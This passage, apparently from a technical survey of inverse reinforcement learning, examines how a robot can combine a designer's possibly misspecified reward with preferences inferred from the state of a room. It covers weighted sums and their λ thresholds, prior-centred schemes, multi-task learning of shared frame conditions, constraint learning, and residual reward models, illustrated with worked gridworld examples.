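Finally, the designer may have written the wrong reward. Besides splitting dishes, the robot waiter might serve empty ones or bring food that nobody at the table wants, and it would keep serving during a power cut. The robot should override the specified reward here, but it cannot infer the right one from the state of the dining room. It would have to work out what the designer meant, or ask.

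Three simple rules give the following results.

| Case | The specified reward always wins | The state always wins | The state decides only what the specified reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Messy room to be cleaned | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Alice's place at the black door | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dusty shelf to be dusted | Right | Wrong | Right |
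| Oxygen in the air | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Waiter paid per dish | Wrong | Little help | Wrong |

The last rule gets as many cases right as the first. It protects the vase, which the first rule does not, but it fails at the black door. The specified reward omits both the vase and the black door, so the rule infers preferences about both from the state.

The robot needs to know why the two sets of weights differ, because no rule can always resolve the disagreement correctly from the weights alone. Suppose the designer gives a point for each object the robot removes from the dining table, and the table is full. If the objects are last night's dirty plates, the robot should follow the designer's instruction. If Alice has just laid the table for guests, a case the designer forgot, it should follow the preferences inferred from the state. When the only relevant feature is the number of objects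 on the table, the designer's weight and the inferred weight can each be the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only those weights must give the same result in both.

### Splitting the task from the frame conditions

For the black door, Shah and colleagues suggest dividing θ_Alice into two parts: θ_task, which describes what Alice was doing ("go to the black door"), and θ_frame, which contains the frame conditions ("don't break vases"). The robot then drops her task and maximises

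θ_frame + λ θ_spec

With the weights calculated above and λ = 1, adding all of θ_Alice to the specified reward gives returns of 10.4 for staying, 5 for the way round and −2.4 for the short way, so the robot stays at the black door. If only the frame conditions are added, staying earns 0 and the other two returns don't change, so the robot goes round the vase. λ no longer has to be large enough to outweigh the reward for Alice's old errand.

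The split would not resolve the other cases. If Alice's room is messy whatever she is doing, the mess looks like a frame condition, and the robot will preserve it. The robot will preserve dust for the same reason if it doesn't know where dust comes from. Even a good split doesn't help a waiter with the wrong reward.

A single snapshot cannot separate Alice's task from the frame conditions, because it shows her at the black door and the vase intact without showing which of the two is part of her task. Shah and Krasheninnikov propose separating them with data from either several people who have different tasks but share the same frame conditions, or one person whose tasks change. If Alice is at the black door on Monday, at her desk on Tuesday and at the window on Wednesday, and the vase is intact each time, then her position is part of the task and keeping the vase intact is a frame condition.

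*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) had already studied a version of this problem. It divides a person's reward into a fixed part, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known reward for the current task, such as parking. In a single task, infinitely many fixed parts explain the same behaviour. But if the robot chooses the tasks, it can find the fixed part quickly by binary search. In each state the person can stay or leave for a reference state worth 0, and the robot varies the task reward for staying. If she stays even when the task reward is −0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to her. Each demonstration halves the remaining range for every state at once, so seven are enough to locate values between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

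When the robot cannot choose the tasks, it may never identify the fixed part, but Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the number of times its plans can fall short of the person's by more than a tolerance ε. With d features, this number grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), because each failure leads to a demonstration that rules out some of the remaining possibilities. These results assume that the robot knows the task reward and sees the person's optimal behaviour, whereas a robot that finds Alice's room doesn't know what she was doing or how she did it.

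### Later attempts to learn the shared part

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) split the reward this way for a simulated robot arm in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They add a known task reward to a learned "common-sense" reward that all tasks share. In one experiment, the true common-sense reward favored a certain arm speed. The common-sense reward learned from one task had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. The arm moved correctly while the algorithm was learning the reward, but a new arm trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even in the same task.

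More demonstrations of the same task with different targets helped only within that task, where new arms reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed. In other tasks they reached 20 to 50%. Training on six different tasks raised the correlation to 0.88 on a task the algorithm had not seen. The arm then completed the task 99% of the time and moved at 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert and 0.32 for an arm with the task reward alone. This is good evidence that varying the tasks, rather than only the targets, identifies the shared part of the reward. However, the shared rewards were very simple, and the training used 10,000 demonstrations per task rather than a few snapshots.

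Other researchers treat the frame conditions as constraints, things the robot must not do. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding constraints that hold across tasks, such as a car's need to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer that behaviour is forbidden if it would have earned the expert more reward but the expert avoided it. With demonstrations of only one task, such a method tends to forbid everything the expert did not do.

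In their maze experiment, a simulated four-legged robot could walk through walls but was penalized for it, and the algorithm had to infer where the walls were from an expert's routes. From one route, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each route separately and averaging the results also failed, but learning from all ten together approximately recovered the walls. To identify a constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues require one distinct expert policy for each combination of state and action. A grid of 100 squares with five actions would require 500. With fewer, they can guarantee approximate safety on average if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones.

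Even with enough data, the shared part may not be a term that can be added to another reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that when people obey a common limit, there may be no single penalty that explains all of their behaviour. Suppose a household allows noise for at most half the day. One person gains 1 from each noisy hour and another gains 5, so both make noise for exactly half the day. A penalty per noisy hour makes stopping there optimal for the first person only if it equals 1, and for the second only if it equals 5. A θ_frame learned from either person would have the wrong size for the other.

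In their driving simulation, penalties learned from left and right turns led to many more violations when the car had to go straight, probably for this reason. Their own method, CoCoRL, instead limits the robot to mixtures of behaviour that people have shown to be safe. It was consistently safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the planner found no acceptable policy, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

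*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, MOCI, which learns individual preferences and shared constraints together. Given 20 unlabelled paths through a grid, half from a walker who likes grass and half from one who likes rocks, MOCI recovered both preferences and inferred that water is forbidden to everyone. But it also forbade harmless squares that neither walker had visited. RLSP made the opposite error with the faraway vase, which the robot broke because Alice had never been near it. Separating the two walkers made surprisingly little difference. A version of MOCI that assumed only one kind of walker found 93.5% of the forbidden squares, compared with 95.5% for the full method, a difference well within the variation between runs.

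### Differing people and changing preferences

MOCI requires the number of kinds of people as an input, but real households don't provide it. RLSP assumes that only one person has shaped the room. If Alice shares it with someone who moves her plants, the plants' position is a compromise that may match neither person's wishes.

The two kinds of data also lead to opposite errors. Comparing several people captures only the preferences they share, so it misses a frame condition that matters to Alice alone, such as the order of the papers on her desk. Watching Alice over many tasks would capture that preference, but also habits she wants to lose, including her messiness.

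Watching Alice for longer also captures changes unrelated to her tasks. If the vase moves from the table to a shelf, she may have needed the table, learned that the shelf is safer, or come to prefer the vase there. Earlier models of imperfect people assumed a fixed policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow behaviour to change as a person learns, but they keep the reward fixed. If Alice's tastes change, old snapshots reflect frame conditions she no longer holds, and a robot that pools them with new ones will protect an arrangement she no longer wants.

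## Adding the two rewards with a weight

RLSP infers a reward from the state, but a robot that maximised only that reward would usually do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the specified reward to it:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

The tradeoff weight λ (lambda) is a positive number that someone has to choose. When λ is close to zero, the robot acts almost entirely on the state-inferred reward. As λ grows, the robot behaves more and more like one that has only the designer's reward. Shah and Krasheninnikov call the sum a "simple heuristic" that they adopted to demonstrate RLSP.

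The addition works feature by feature. If the designer gave a feature no weight, its final weight is the one RLSP inferred, whatever λ is. This is how a penalty for broken vases gets into the robot's reward. Weights with the same sign reinforce each other, while weights with opposite signs partly cancel, and λ determines the sign of the sum. In the earlier example of the messy room, the robot wrongly concluded that a clean room is worth −2 to Alice. If the designer gives 1 point for a clean room, the final weight is λ − 2, so the robot has a reason to clean only if λ is above 2.

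This formula requires both rewards to use the same features. Shah and colleagues also give a version without that requirement:

R_final(s) = θ_Alice · f_Alice(s) + λ R_spec(s)

Here f_Alice(s) lists the features that the inference used, and R_spec can be any function of the state, because the sum only requires one number from each reward for every state. For example, the designer's reward could be a short program that checks whether the robot is at the purple door, while the inferred reward could use features learned by a neural network, as in Deep RLSP.

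### The thresholds in Alice's room

Suppose the robot has inferred θ_Alice = (0, −0.4, 0.05) from Alice's room. These made-up weights give no reward for the purple door, a penalty of 0.4 for each step with the vase broken (which happens to equal the true penalty), and a small reward of 0.05 for the black door, because Alice was standing there. A plan's return under the summed reward is its inferred return plus λ times its specified return.

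| Plan | Inferred return | Specified return | Return under the sum | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Way round | 0 | 5 | 5λ | 5 |
| Short way, through the vase | −3.6 | 7 | 7λ − 3.6 | 3.4 |

Going round the vase scores higher than staying at the black door when 5λ > 0.5, which means λ > 0.1. The short way, which breaks the vase, scores higher than going round when 7λ − 3.6 > 5λ, which means λ > 1.8. The robot therefore stays at the door if λ is below 0.1, goes round the vase if λ is between 0.1 and 1.8, and breaks the vase if λ is above 1.8.

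The robot's behaviour stays the same within each range of λ and changes abruptly at the thresholds. Shah and colleagues saw the same sharp changes in their grid worlds. The designer has plenty of leeway in this room, since the upper threshold is 18 times the lower one, but a λ outside that range makes the robot either useless or destructive.

If the inferred penalty for a broken vase is v per step and the inferred reward for the black door is d per step, the two thresholds are

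lower threshold = 10d / 5 = 2d

upper threshold = 9v / 2 = 4.5v

The weight λ must be large enough to outweigh the liking for the black door and get the robot moving, but small enough that the penalty for the vase still keeps the robot from taking the shortcut.

Suppose the inferred penalty is only 0.02, perhaps because Alice seldom walked near the vase. The upper threshold falls to 0.09, which is below the lower threshold of 0.1. The robot stays put until λ reaches about 0.097 and then goes straight through the vase. No value of λ makes it go round. With these door weights, the penalty has to be above 0.022 for any λ to do so.

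If the robot adds only the frame conditions, there is no lower threshold, and any positive λ makes it leave. The upper threshold is still 1.8 for a penalty of 0.4 and 0.09 for a penalty of 0.02. Some values of λ therefore make the robot go around the vase even with the weak penalty, but the designer must still keep λ below the upper threshold to protect the vase.

### Why λ has no meaning by itself

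A value of λ can be judged only together with the sizes of the two rewards it combines. The weights inferred in the previous section, about 1.04 for the black door and −1.04 for a broken vase, put the thresholds at about 2.1 and 4.7, so a robot with λ = 1 stayed where it was. With the weights used here, a robot with λ = 1 goes round the vase.

Suppose the designer gives 100 points for each step at the purple door instead of 1. The task is the same, and a robot with only this reward still takes the short way. But the thresholds for the sum fall to 0.001 and 0.018, so a robot with λ = 1 now breaks the vase. If the designer's reward stays at 1 point and θ_Alice is multiplied by 20 instead, the best plan under θ_Alice is still to stay at the black door, but the thresholds rise to 2 and 36. A robot with λ = 1 then never leaves that door. Rescaling either reward multiplies both thresholds by the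 same factor, so the upper one is always 18 times the lower one, but the designer doesn't know where the range begins.

A designer can choose any convenient unit for the specified reward, while the size of θ_Alice depends partly on the prior. In the earlier example with two routes, the vase weight was −0.35 under a narrow prior and −0.48 under a wider one, which gives upper thresholds for λ of about 1.6 and 2.2. A robot with λ = 2 would therefore break the vase under the narrower prior and spare it under the wider one, although Alice and her room are the same. More generally, Shah and colleagues point out that widening the prior has the same effect as lowering λ.

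The upper threshold also depends on the length of the task. If the robot has 20 steps instead of ten, the short way still gains only two steps at the purple door, but it leaves the vase broken for 19 steps rather than nine, so the threshold rises from 1.8 to 3.8. A weight of λ = 3 would therefore work when the designer tested it on the longer task, but the robot would break the vase on the shorter one.

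A robot with several jobs may have no λ that suits all of them. In the messy room it needs a λ above 2 to have a reason to clean, and in the vase room it needs one below 1.8. Raising λ to override a false inference about mess also weakens the correct inference about the vase, because λ multiplies the whole specified reward.

One remedy is to divide each reward by the spread of its returns over the available plans. In Alice's room the standard deviation is about 2.94 for the specified returns and 1.83 for the inferred ones, so dividing by them is equivalent to setting λ to 0.62, and the robot goes round the vase. This makes the units irrelevant, but it also removes any difference between strong and trivial preferences. If the inferred reward contains only a vase penalty, the robot goes round the vase whether that penalty is 0.4 or 0.001, because dividing by the spread gives both penalties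 the same influence.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) shows the effect of unequal scales in a simulated kitchen. One reward gave 1 for avocado toast, and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. Since either could be right, the researchers wanted the robot to make dough, which both recipes need, and then stop. They used a planner designed to keep options open, but a robot given the sum of the rewards made toast every time. The sum is a single reward, so the planner had no uncertainty about the reward to account for, and toast earned more than cake. A different λ could have switched the robot from toast to cake, but no λ could have made it stop at dough, which earns nothing under either reward.

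### The gridworld experiments

Shah and colleagues tested the sum in a set of grid worlds. For each world they wrote a true reward, a specified reward that usually left something out, and a starting state for Alice. The robot knew this starting state in this comparison. They scored each robot by its expected true return as a fraction of the best possible.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares the sum with three other methods. The simplest follows the specified reward alone. The deviation penalty subtracts points for any difference between the features of the current state and those of s₀. Relative reachability subtracts points when the robot makes states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

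| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Sum with the RLSP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
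| Room with far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, the inferred penalty for broken vases was enough for the robot to reach the purple door without breaking anything. A penalty for changing features and a penalty for making states unreachable worked equally well here, because breaking the vase changes a feature and makes every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable. The result shows that the sum of the two rewards can protect a vase, but a robot could have done this without inferring anything about Alice.

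In the toy train world, the specified reward still covered only the purple door. RLSP inferred penalties for a broken vase and a broken train, so the robot walked over a carpet and left both objects intact. Relative reachability led to the same route, because a broken train stays broken. The deviation penalty, however, made the robot step on the moving train.

In the apple world, where the specified reward is zero, the robot harvested apples because RLSP had inferred that Alice wanted them in the basket. RLSP also gave a negative weight to apples on the trees and a small positive weight to carrying an apple. The two penalties can only discourage actions, so neither gave the robot a reason to pick apples. Since λ multiplies a specified reward of zero, it has no effect here, so this world tests the inference but not how to combine two rewards.

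In the battery world, the train cannot break but needs a new battery every ten steps, and Alice has used one of her two batteries. RLSP inferred that she wants the train to run and also that she dislikes batteries, because her actions fit both explanations almost equally well. The true reward is for a running train and for being at the purple door. The specified reward is the same as the true one in the easy version, but in the hard version it rewards only being at the door.

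With the sum of the two rewards, the robot succeeded in both versions. It picked up the remaining battery, delivered it to the train, and otherwise stayed at the purple door. With the specified reward alone, it let the train stop in the hard version. Both side-effect penalties applied to taking the battery, so with either one the robot failed in the hard version and succeeded in the easy version only if the penalty was small enough.

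The easy version is the only world in which the designer made no mistake, so it tests whether adding an inferred reward does harm when the robot doesn't need one. It did no harm here, even though the inferred reward wrongly penalized having batteries, because the robot's task was to use one up. The same error would cause problems if Alice asked the robot to buy more batteries.

With the far-away vase, the inferred penalty v is close to zero, so hardly any λ is small enough to protect the vase.

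Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method, including the two penalties, which makes the comparison fair. But tuning λ requires knowing which behaviour is good, and the researchers knew this because they had written the true reward for these worlds themselves. The experiments therefore show that a suitable λ exists in five of the six worlds, but not whether a designer could find it for a real home, where nobody can compute the true return.

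A household robot would have to arrive with a λ chosen elsewhere. One could test this by tuning λ in some rooms and then using the same value in others with different tasks, lengths and histories. The calculations above suggest that the reused value could fail even if all the inferred weights were correct. Shah and colleagues varied the balance between the rewards within three of the worlds when they compared addition with a Bayesian method, but that measures the room for error in a known world.

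### The case for a weighted sum

The best-known theoretical argument for adding rewards is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns groups whose members each have consistent preferences over risky prospects. If the group's preferences are also consistent, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite this theorem as the counterpart of adding rewards, with the two reward functions in place of two people's utilities.

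Maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards, with fixed positive weights, leads to a Pareto-optimal plan. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better under one reward without being worse under the other. If another plan were better under one reward and no worse under the other, it would have a higher weighted sum, so the robot would have chosen it.

In Alice's room, this excludes plans that only waste time. A robot that dawdled on the way round the vase would get 4 points at the purple door instead of 5 without protecting the vase any better, so no positive λ would make it dawdle. Staying, going round the vase and going through it are all Pareto-optimal, however. The argument supports using some weighted sum but does not help the designer choose among these three plans.

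It also assumes that the utilities are correct, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues note. That assumption fails in the vase example, where the inferred penalty of 0.02 is too small. A robot that picks its plan at random, going through the vase five times out of seven and staying put the other two, gets an average specified return of 5, the same as for the way round. Its average inferred return is about 0.014, while the way round has 0. The gamble is therefore at least as good as the way round under both rewards, which is why no λ selects the way round. Yet Alice's average true return from the gamble is about 2.4, less than half of the 5 she gets from the way round.

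In Harsanyi's problem, two people can also want different things and both be right about what they want, so a compromise gives each of them part of it. The robot's two rewards are both guides to what one person wants. If one of them is wrong, as with the inference that Alice likes a messy room, compromising with it doesn't help her.

### A compromise that neither reward would produce alone

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov et al.) raises a more specific objection, using an example with three outcomes.

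| Outcome | Features | First reward, (1, 0, 0) | Second reward, (0, 1, 0) | Sum, (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises only the first reward chooses A, one that maximises only the second chooses B, and one that maximises the sum chooses C. Both A and B have the third feature, but C lacks it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues hold that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour on some feature, this agreement is evidence about what the person wants, and a combined reward should preserve that behaviour. The sum does not, because neither reward gives the third feature any weight. Changing λ hardly helps, since the robot chooses C for every value between about 0.11 and 9.

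A robot should sometimes choose a plan that neither reward favours on its own. In Alice's room, a robot with only the specified reward goes through the vase, and a robot with only the inferred reward stays at the black door. The best of the three plans is to go round the vase, which keeps 5 of the 7 points available at the purple door and avoids all the damage to the vase. A sum of the two rewards that leads the robot to go round therefore gives Alice what she needs.

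Whether C is a bad choice depends on the true value of the third feature, w. If both rewards are right about the first two features, A and B are worth 1 + w and C is worth 1.8, so C is best unless w is above 0.8. If only one reward is right and nobody knows which, choosing between A and B at random yields 0.5 + w on average and C yields 0.9, so C is better if w is below 0.4. The compromise is therefore reasonable unless the rewards leave out something important.

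The same thing can happen in Alice's room if there is a second vase on the way round, in a corner where Alice never walks. RLSP then gives this vase a weight of almost zero. The robot leaves it whole if it stays or takes the short way. But with λ = 1, a robot that maximizes the sum takes the way round and breaks the second vase at its third step. If Alice cares as much about this vase as about the first, the true return of the way round falls from 5 to 1.8, below the 3.4 of the short way.

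This makes the objection more serious for a state-inferred reward than the abstract example suggests. A robot that stands still preserves everything in the room, including things whose value RLSP failed to infer. Once the specified reward gets the robot moving, the robot protects only the things that have an inferred weight.

### Averaging learned rewards

More recent experiments have combined rewards in a similar way without tuning a separate weight for each source. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models (networks that predict reward) on six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between such descriptions. They averaged the six predictions and used the average as the reward for training a simulated body.

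For the running task HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single type of feedback and clearly better than the typical single type. For the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the models that were more certain of their predictions, but this failed in other ways, and they suspect the certainty estimates were poorly calibrated.

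In their preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, the models' outputs differed in scale, so the researchers standardised each one with a running mean and standard deviation before averaging. Corrections were the least useful type of feedback, and every pair that left them out did better than either of its members alone. Combinations of three types also improved markedly without corrections. Averaging standardised outputs gives a poor source as much weight as a good one, so someone still has to decide which sources should get less.

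*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with a method that infers one reward from all the feedback together. A score of 100 means performing as well as a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 means acting at random.

| Task | Average of separate rewards | One reward inferred from all feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid world with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
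| Grid world with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Simulated moon landing | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Averaging came close in the first world but fell far behind in the other three tasks. In the moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, so averaging them with other feedback lost much of what the robot had learned from them. Baur and colleagues attribute the poor results to the different scales of the separately trained rewards and to the loss of information that is useful only when a method considers all the feedback at once.

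Averaging was unreliable in these experiments, even though they used simulated feedback on a single true reward and none of the feedback types had a built-in preference for leaving the world as it was. A robot that adds a designer's reward to one inferred from the state faces the same problems of scale and quality, and its two sources also disagree in a predictable direction.

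## Using the designer's reward as the centre of a prior

Shah and colleagues also tried having the robot start its inference of Alice's reward from the specified reward, rather than infer her reward first and add the specified reward afterwards.

In the first scheme, the Gaussian prior that keeps RLSP's weights from growing forever is centred at zero. In the second, it is centred on θ_spec, with standard deviation σ. The prior now adds

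−(θ − θ_spec)/σ²

to the gradient, which pulls each weight towards the designer's value instead of towards zero. RLSP then searches for the most probable weights as before, and the robot uses the result as its final reward, with nothing left to add.

The designer no longer has to choose λ, but σ now controls the same trade-off. When σ is small, the final weights stay close to θ_spec and the robot is bold; as σ grows, the evidence from s₀ can move the weights further from θ_spec, and the robot becomes more conservative.

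### Why Alice's instruction is a poor guess at her past reward

Shah and colleagues call this method "another simple heuristic", though they admit it might look like a principled Bayesian one. A prior should describe what the robot has reason to believe before it sees the room. With a Gaussian centred on θ_spec, the robot believes that Alice was probably already pursuing what she now asks for. But people give instructions to get something changed, so her past reward differs from θ_spec in a predictable direction, and the prior leaves this out.

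In the running example, the prior gives a 16% probability that Alice's own weight for the purple door was below zero when σ = 1, and a probability of about 3 in 10 million when σ = 0.2. But the robot finds her at the black door, and she may be sending it to the purple door because she would rather not go there herself.

Centring the prior somewhere else would not solve the problem because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the final reward will lead the robot to do the task only if the prior gives θ_spec a high probability. The same weights have to both account for Alice's past behaviour and determine what the robot does now. Putting the designer's reward in the prior makes the conflict between the two rewards harder to see but does not remove it.

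### How the two schemes are related

Shah and colleagues compare the two schemes only by experiment. The derivation below is not from their paper, and its numbers are made up.

Both schemes produce θ_spec plus a correction, and both keep the correction small with the same Gaussian penalty. Under addition with λ = 1, RLSP computes how probable the room's state s₀ would be if the correction were Alice's whole reward, so the correction does not depend on θ_spec. The prior-centred scheme instead computes this probability as if her reward were θ_spec plus the correction.

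An approximation turns this into a formula. Take one feature at a time, and suppose that the evidence from the state has the shape of a Gaussian:

ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ constant − ½ h (θ − m)²

Here m is the weight that best explains the state, and h is the precision, which measures how sharply the state distinguishes m from other weights. For the prior-centred scheme, the most probable weight is the one at which the pull of the evidence and the pull of the prior cancel:

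h (m − θ) + (θ_spec − θ)/σ² = 0

θ_prior = (h·m + θ_spec/σ²) / (h + 1/σ²)

For addition, the inference uses a prior centred at zero, so θ_spec drops out of the fraction and comes in afterwards:

θ_sum = h·m / (h + 1/σ²) + θ_spec

Subtracting one from the other gives

θ_sum − θ_prior = k θ_spec, where k = h / (h + 1/σ²)

The fraction k, the state's share of the influence on a weight, rises from 0 towards 1 as σ grows. The prior-centred scheme gives the designer the remaining share, 1 − k, while addition always includes the designer's weight in full. The two schemes assign the same weight to a feature if the designer gave it no weight or if the state contains no evidence about it.

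In the messy room, the inferred weight for cleanliness was −2 and the designer's is 1. If k is the state's share, the final weight is 1 − 2k under addition and 1 − 3k under the prior-centred scheme. The robot therefore has a reason to clean if k is below a half under addition, but only if k is below a third under the prior-centred scheme.

### The three plans at different values of σ

For Alice's room, suppose m = (−1, −0.8, 0.1) and h = (0.25, 1, 1), with the features in the order purple door, broken vase, black door. The first centre is negative because Alice was not at the purple door, and its precision is low because she could have had many reasons to be elsewhere. The specified weights are still (1, 0, 0).

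| σ | Scheme | Final weights | Stay | Way round | Short way | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Prior-centred | (0.98, −0.03, 0.004) | 0.04 | 4.90 | 6.58 | Breaks the vase |
| 0.2 | Addition | (0.99, −0.03, 0.004) | 0.04 | 4.95 | 6.65 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | Prior-centred | (0.60, −0.40, 0.05) | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.60 | Goes round |
| 1 | Addition | (0.80, −0.40, 0.05) | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 | Goes round |
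| 3 | Prior-centred | (−0.38, −0.72, 0.09) | 0.90 | −1.92 | −9.17 | Stays |
| 3 | Addition | (0.31, −0.72, 0.09) | 0.90 | 1.54 | −4.33 | Goes round |

Both schemes give the vase and the black door the same weights at every σ, because the designer left those features out. They differ only in the weight for the purple door. At σ = 3, the state's share of that weight is 69%, which is enough to turn the designer's 1 point into a penalty in the prior-centred scheme. The robot treats Alice's absence from the purple door as evidence that it should not go there either, which is the mistake Shah and colleagues warn about.

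Solving for the values of σ at which the robot's choice changes shows that it goes round the vase when σ is between about 0.56 and 1.72 under the prior-centred scheme, and between about 0.59 and 4.14 under addition. The lower limits are almost equal, but with addition the prior can be much wider before the robot stops doing its task.

This advantage depends on the designer being right about the purple door. Suppose the designer gives 100 points per step instead of 1. Under addition with λ = 1, the robot breaks the vase at every σ, because the inferred penalty never exceeds 0.8 while the reward for the purple door never falls below 99. Only a smaller λ would prevent this. Under the prior-centred scheme, the robot goes round the vase if σ is between about 9.2 and 18.2, because a wide enough prior lets inference from the state override an inflated weight. If the designer had already chosen σ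 = 1, the robot would still break the vase, so the choice of units matters in both schemes.

Addition can also count the same preference twice. Suppose the state's centre for the purple door is +1, the same as the designer's weight, and its centre for a broken vase is −0.3. At σ = 3, the prior-centred scheme leaves the weight for the purple door at 1 and the robot goes round the vase, whereas addition raises the weight to 1.69 and the robot breaks the vase.

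### What the approximation leaves out

Evidence about reward weights is commonly fitted with a Gaussian. For a robot that learns from demonstrations, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, draw samples from the posterior and summarise them by a mean and a covariance matrix. A Gaussian describes the evidence from a single state less well. As the example with two routes showed, the evidence from an intact vase has no peak, so no finite m explains it best. The inferred weight in that example was −0.48 at σ = 2, and it would reach −0.78 at σ = 10. The formula replaces this slow growth in magnitude with a ceiling, which is tolerable for moderate σ.

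The formula also treats the features separately, although the evidence can link them. If Alice had wanted to be at the purple door, as the centre of the prior implies, she would often have been tempted to take the shorter route, which breaks the vase. The intact vase would then be stronger evidence that she cared about keeping it whole. If the approximation includes an interaction of 0.25 between the two features, the vase penalty at σ = 1 is about 0.10 larger under the prior-centred scheme than under addition. The claim that the schemes agree on features the designer's reward leaves out is therefore exact only when the evidence about each feature is separate.

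### The published comparison

Shah and colleagues compared the schemes in three of their grid worlds: the room with the vase, the toy train and the batteries. They left out the apple world because its specified reward is zero, which makes the two schemes identical. They again scored the robot by its share of the best possible true return.

The experiment tested how much worse each scheme performs when the designer sets the balance badly. For the prior-centred scheme, it varied σ. For addition, it fixed λ at 1 and varied the σ of the zero-centred prior. Varying λ would have been the more obvious choice, but varying σ gave both schemes the same adjustable number. Widening the zero-centred prior acts like lowering λ.

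They also varied how strictly the robot followed its final reward. At a planning temperature of 0, the robot always takes the best action, so its behaviour changes abruptly or not at all as σ changes, and the two schemes often give the same results. At temperatures of 0.1 and 1, the robot chooses noisily, as the model of Alice does, with more randomness at the higher temperature. A small change in the weights then produces a small change in behaviour, which makes differences between the schemes easier to see.

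The example of Alice's room shows roughly how the temperature affects the true return. The table gives the average true return as a share of the best possible 5 points, assuming the robot makes one noisy choice among the three plans. The robots in the experiment instead made a noisy choice at every step.

| σ | Prior-centred, temperature 0 | Addition, temperature 0 | Prior-centred, temperature 1 | Addition, temperature 1 |
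|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 68% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% |

At σ = 1, both robots choose the same plan at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 addition does slightly better because it leaves a larger gap between going round and staying. Noise can also help a robot with bad weights. At σ = 0.2, it sometimes goes round the vase by accident.

In the published experiment, the two schemes performed very similarly overall, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust. The derivation explains the similarity fairly well, because the designer's mistake in the room and the toy train world was to leave out the vase and the train, and the schemes agree on those features. The derivation also predicts the direction of the small difference. The specified rewards in these worlds were incomplete, but what they did reward was worth pursuing,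 so addition, which always counts them in full, should do better with a wide prior.

The paper does not explain why the difference was so small, although the made-up numbers produce a large one at σ = 3. One possible reason is that the states in the grid worlds contained little evidence about the purple door. If the precision for that door were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the robot would go round the vase at σ = 3 under both schemes. The published curves cannot confirm this explanation because they show returns rather than weights.

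The experiment is weak evidence for choosing addition. It covers only three small worlds. The prior-centred scheme should do better when the designer rewards something harmful or uses an inflated scale, and neither happened in any of these worlds. The experiment does suggest that a designer gains little from the Bayesian form alone. Shah and colleagues also favour addition because it works when the two rewards use different features.

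### Starting from a reward and learning a correction

Later work has removed that last limitation. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a designer's "best guess" and train a neural network to correct it:

final reward = starting reward + learned correction

Cao and colleagues fit the correction so that its sum with the starting reward explains a person's choices between pairs of short clips of robot behaviour. The theory behind the method penalises large corrections, so this is the prior-centred scheme with a different kind of evidence. The starting reward can be any function, because the network only takes its value as an input. In practice, they replaced the penalty with a hard limit that keeps the correction between −1 and 1, and standardised the starting reward so that the two had comparable scales. Like σ in the grid worlds, these steps help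 control how far the final reward can move from the starting one.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. The starting rewards came from a person, from the language model GPT-5 or from imitation of demonstrations. On the robot-arm tasks, every version clearly outperformed PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from choices. When the researchers took a reward learned by imitation and continued training it on choices, the robot's success at pressing a button levelled off at 20%, but it reached 100% when they kept that reward fixed and added a separate correction. The method also worked with starting rewards whose meaning had been reversed.

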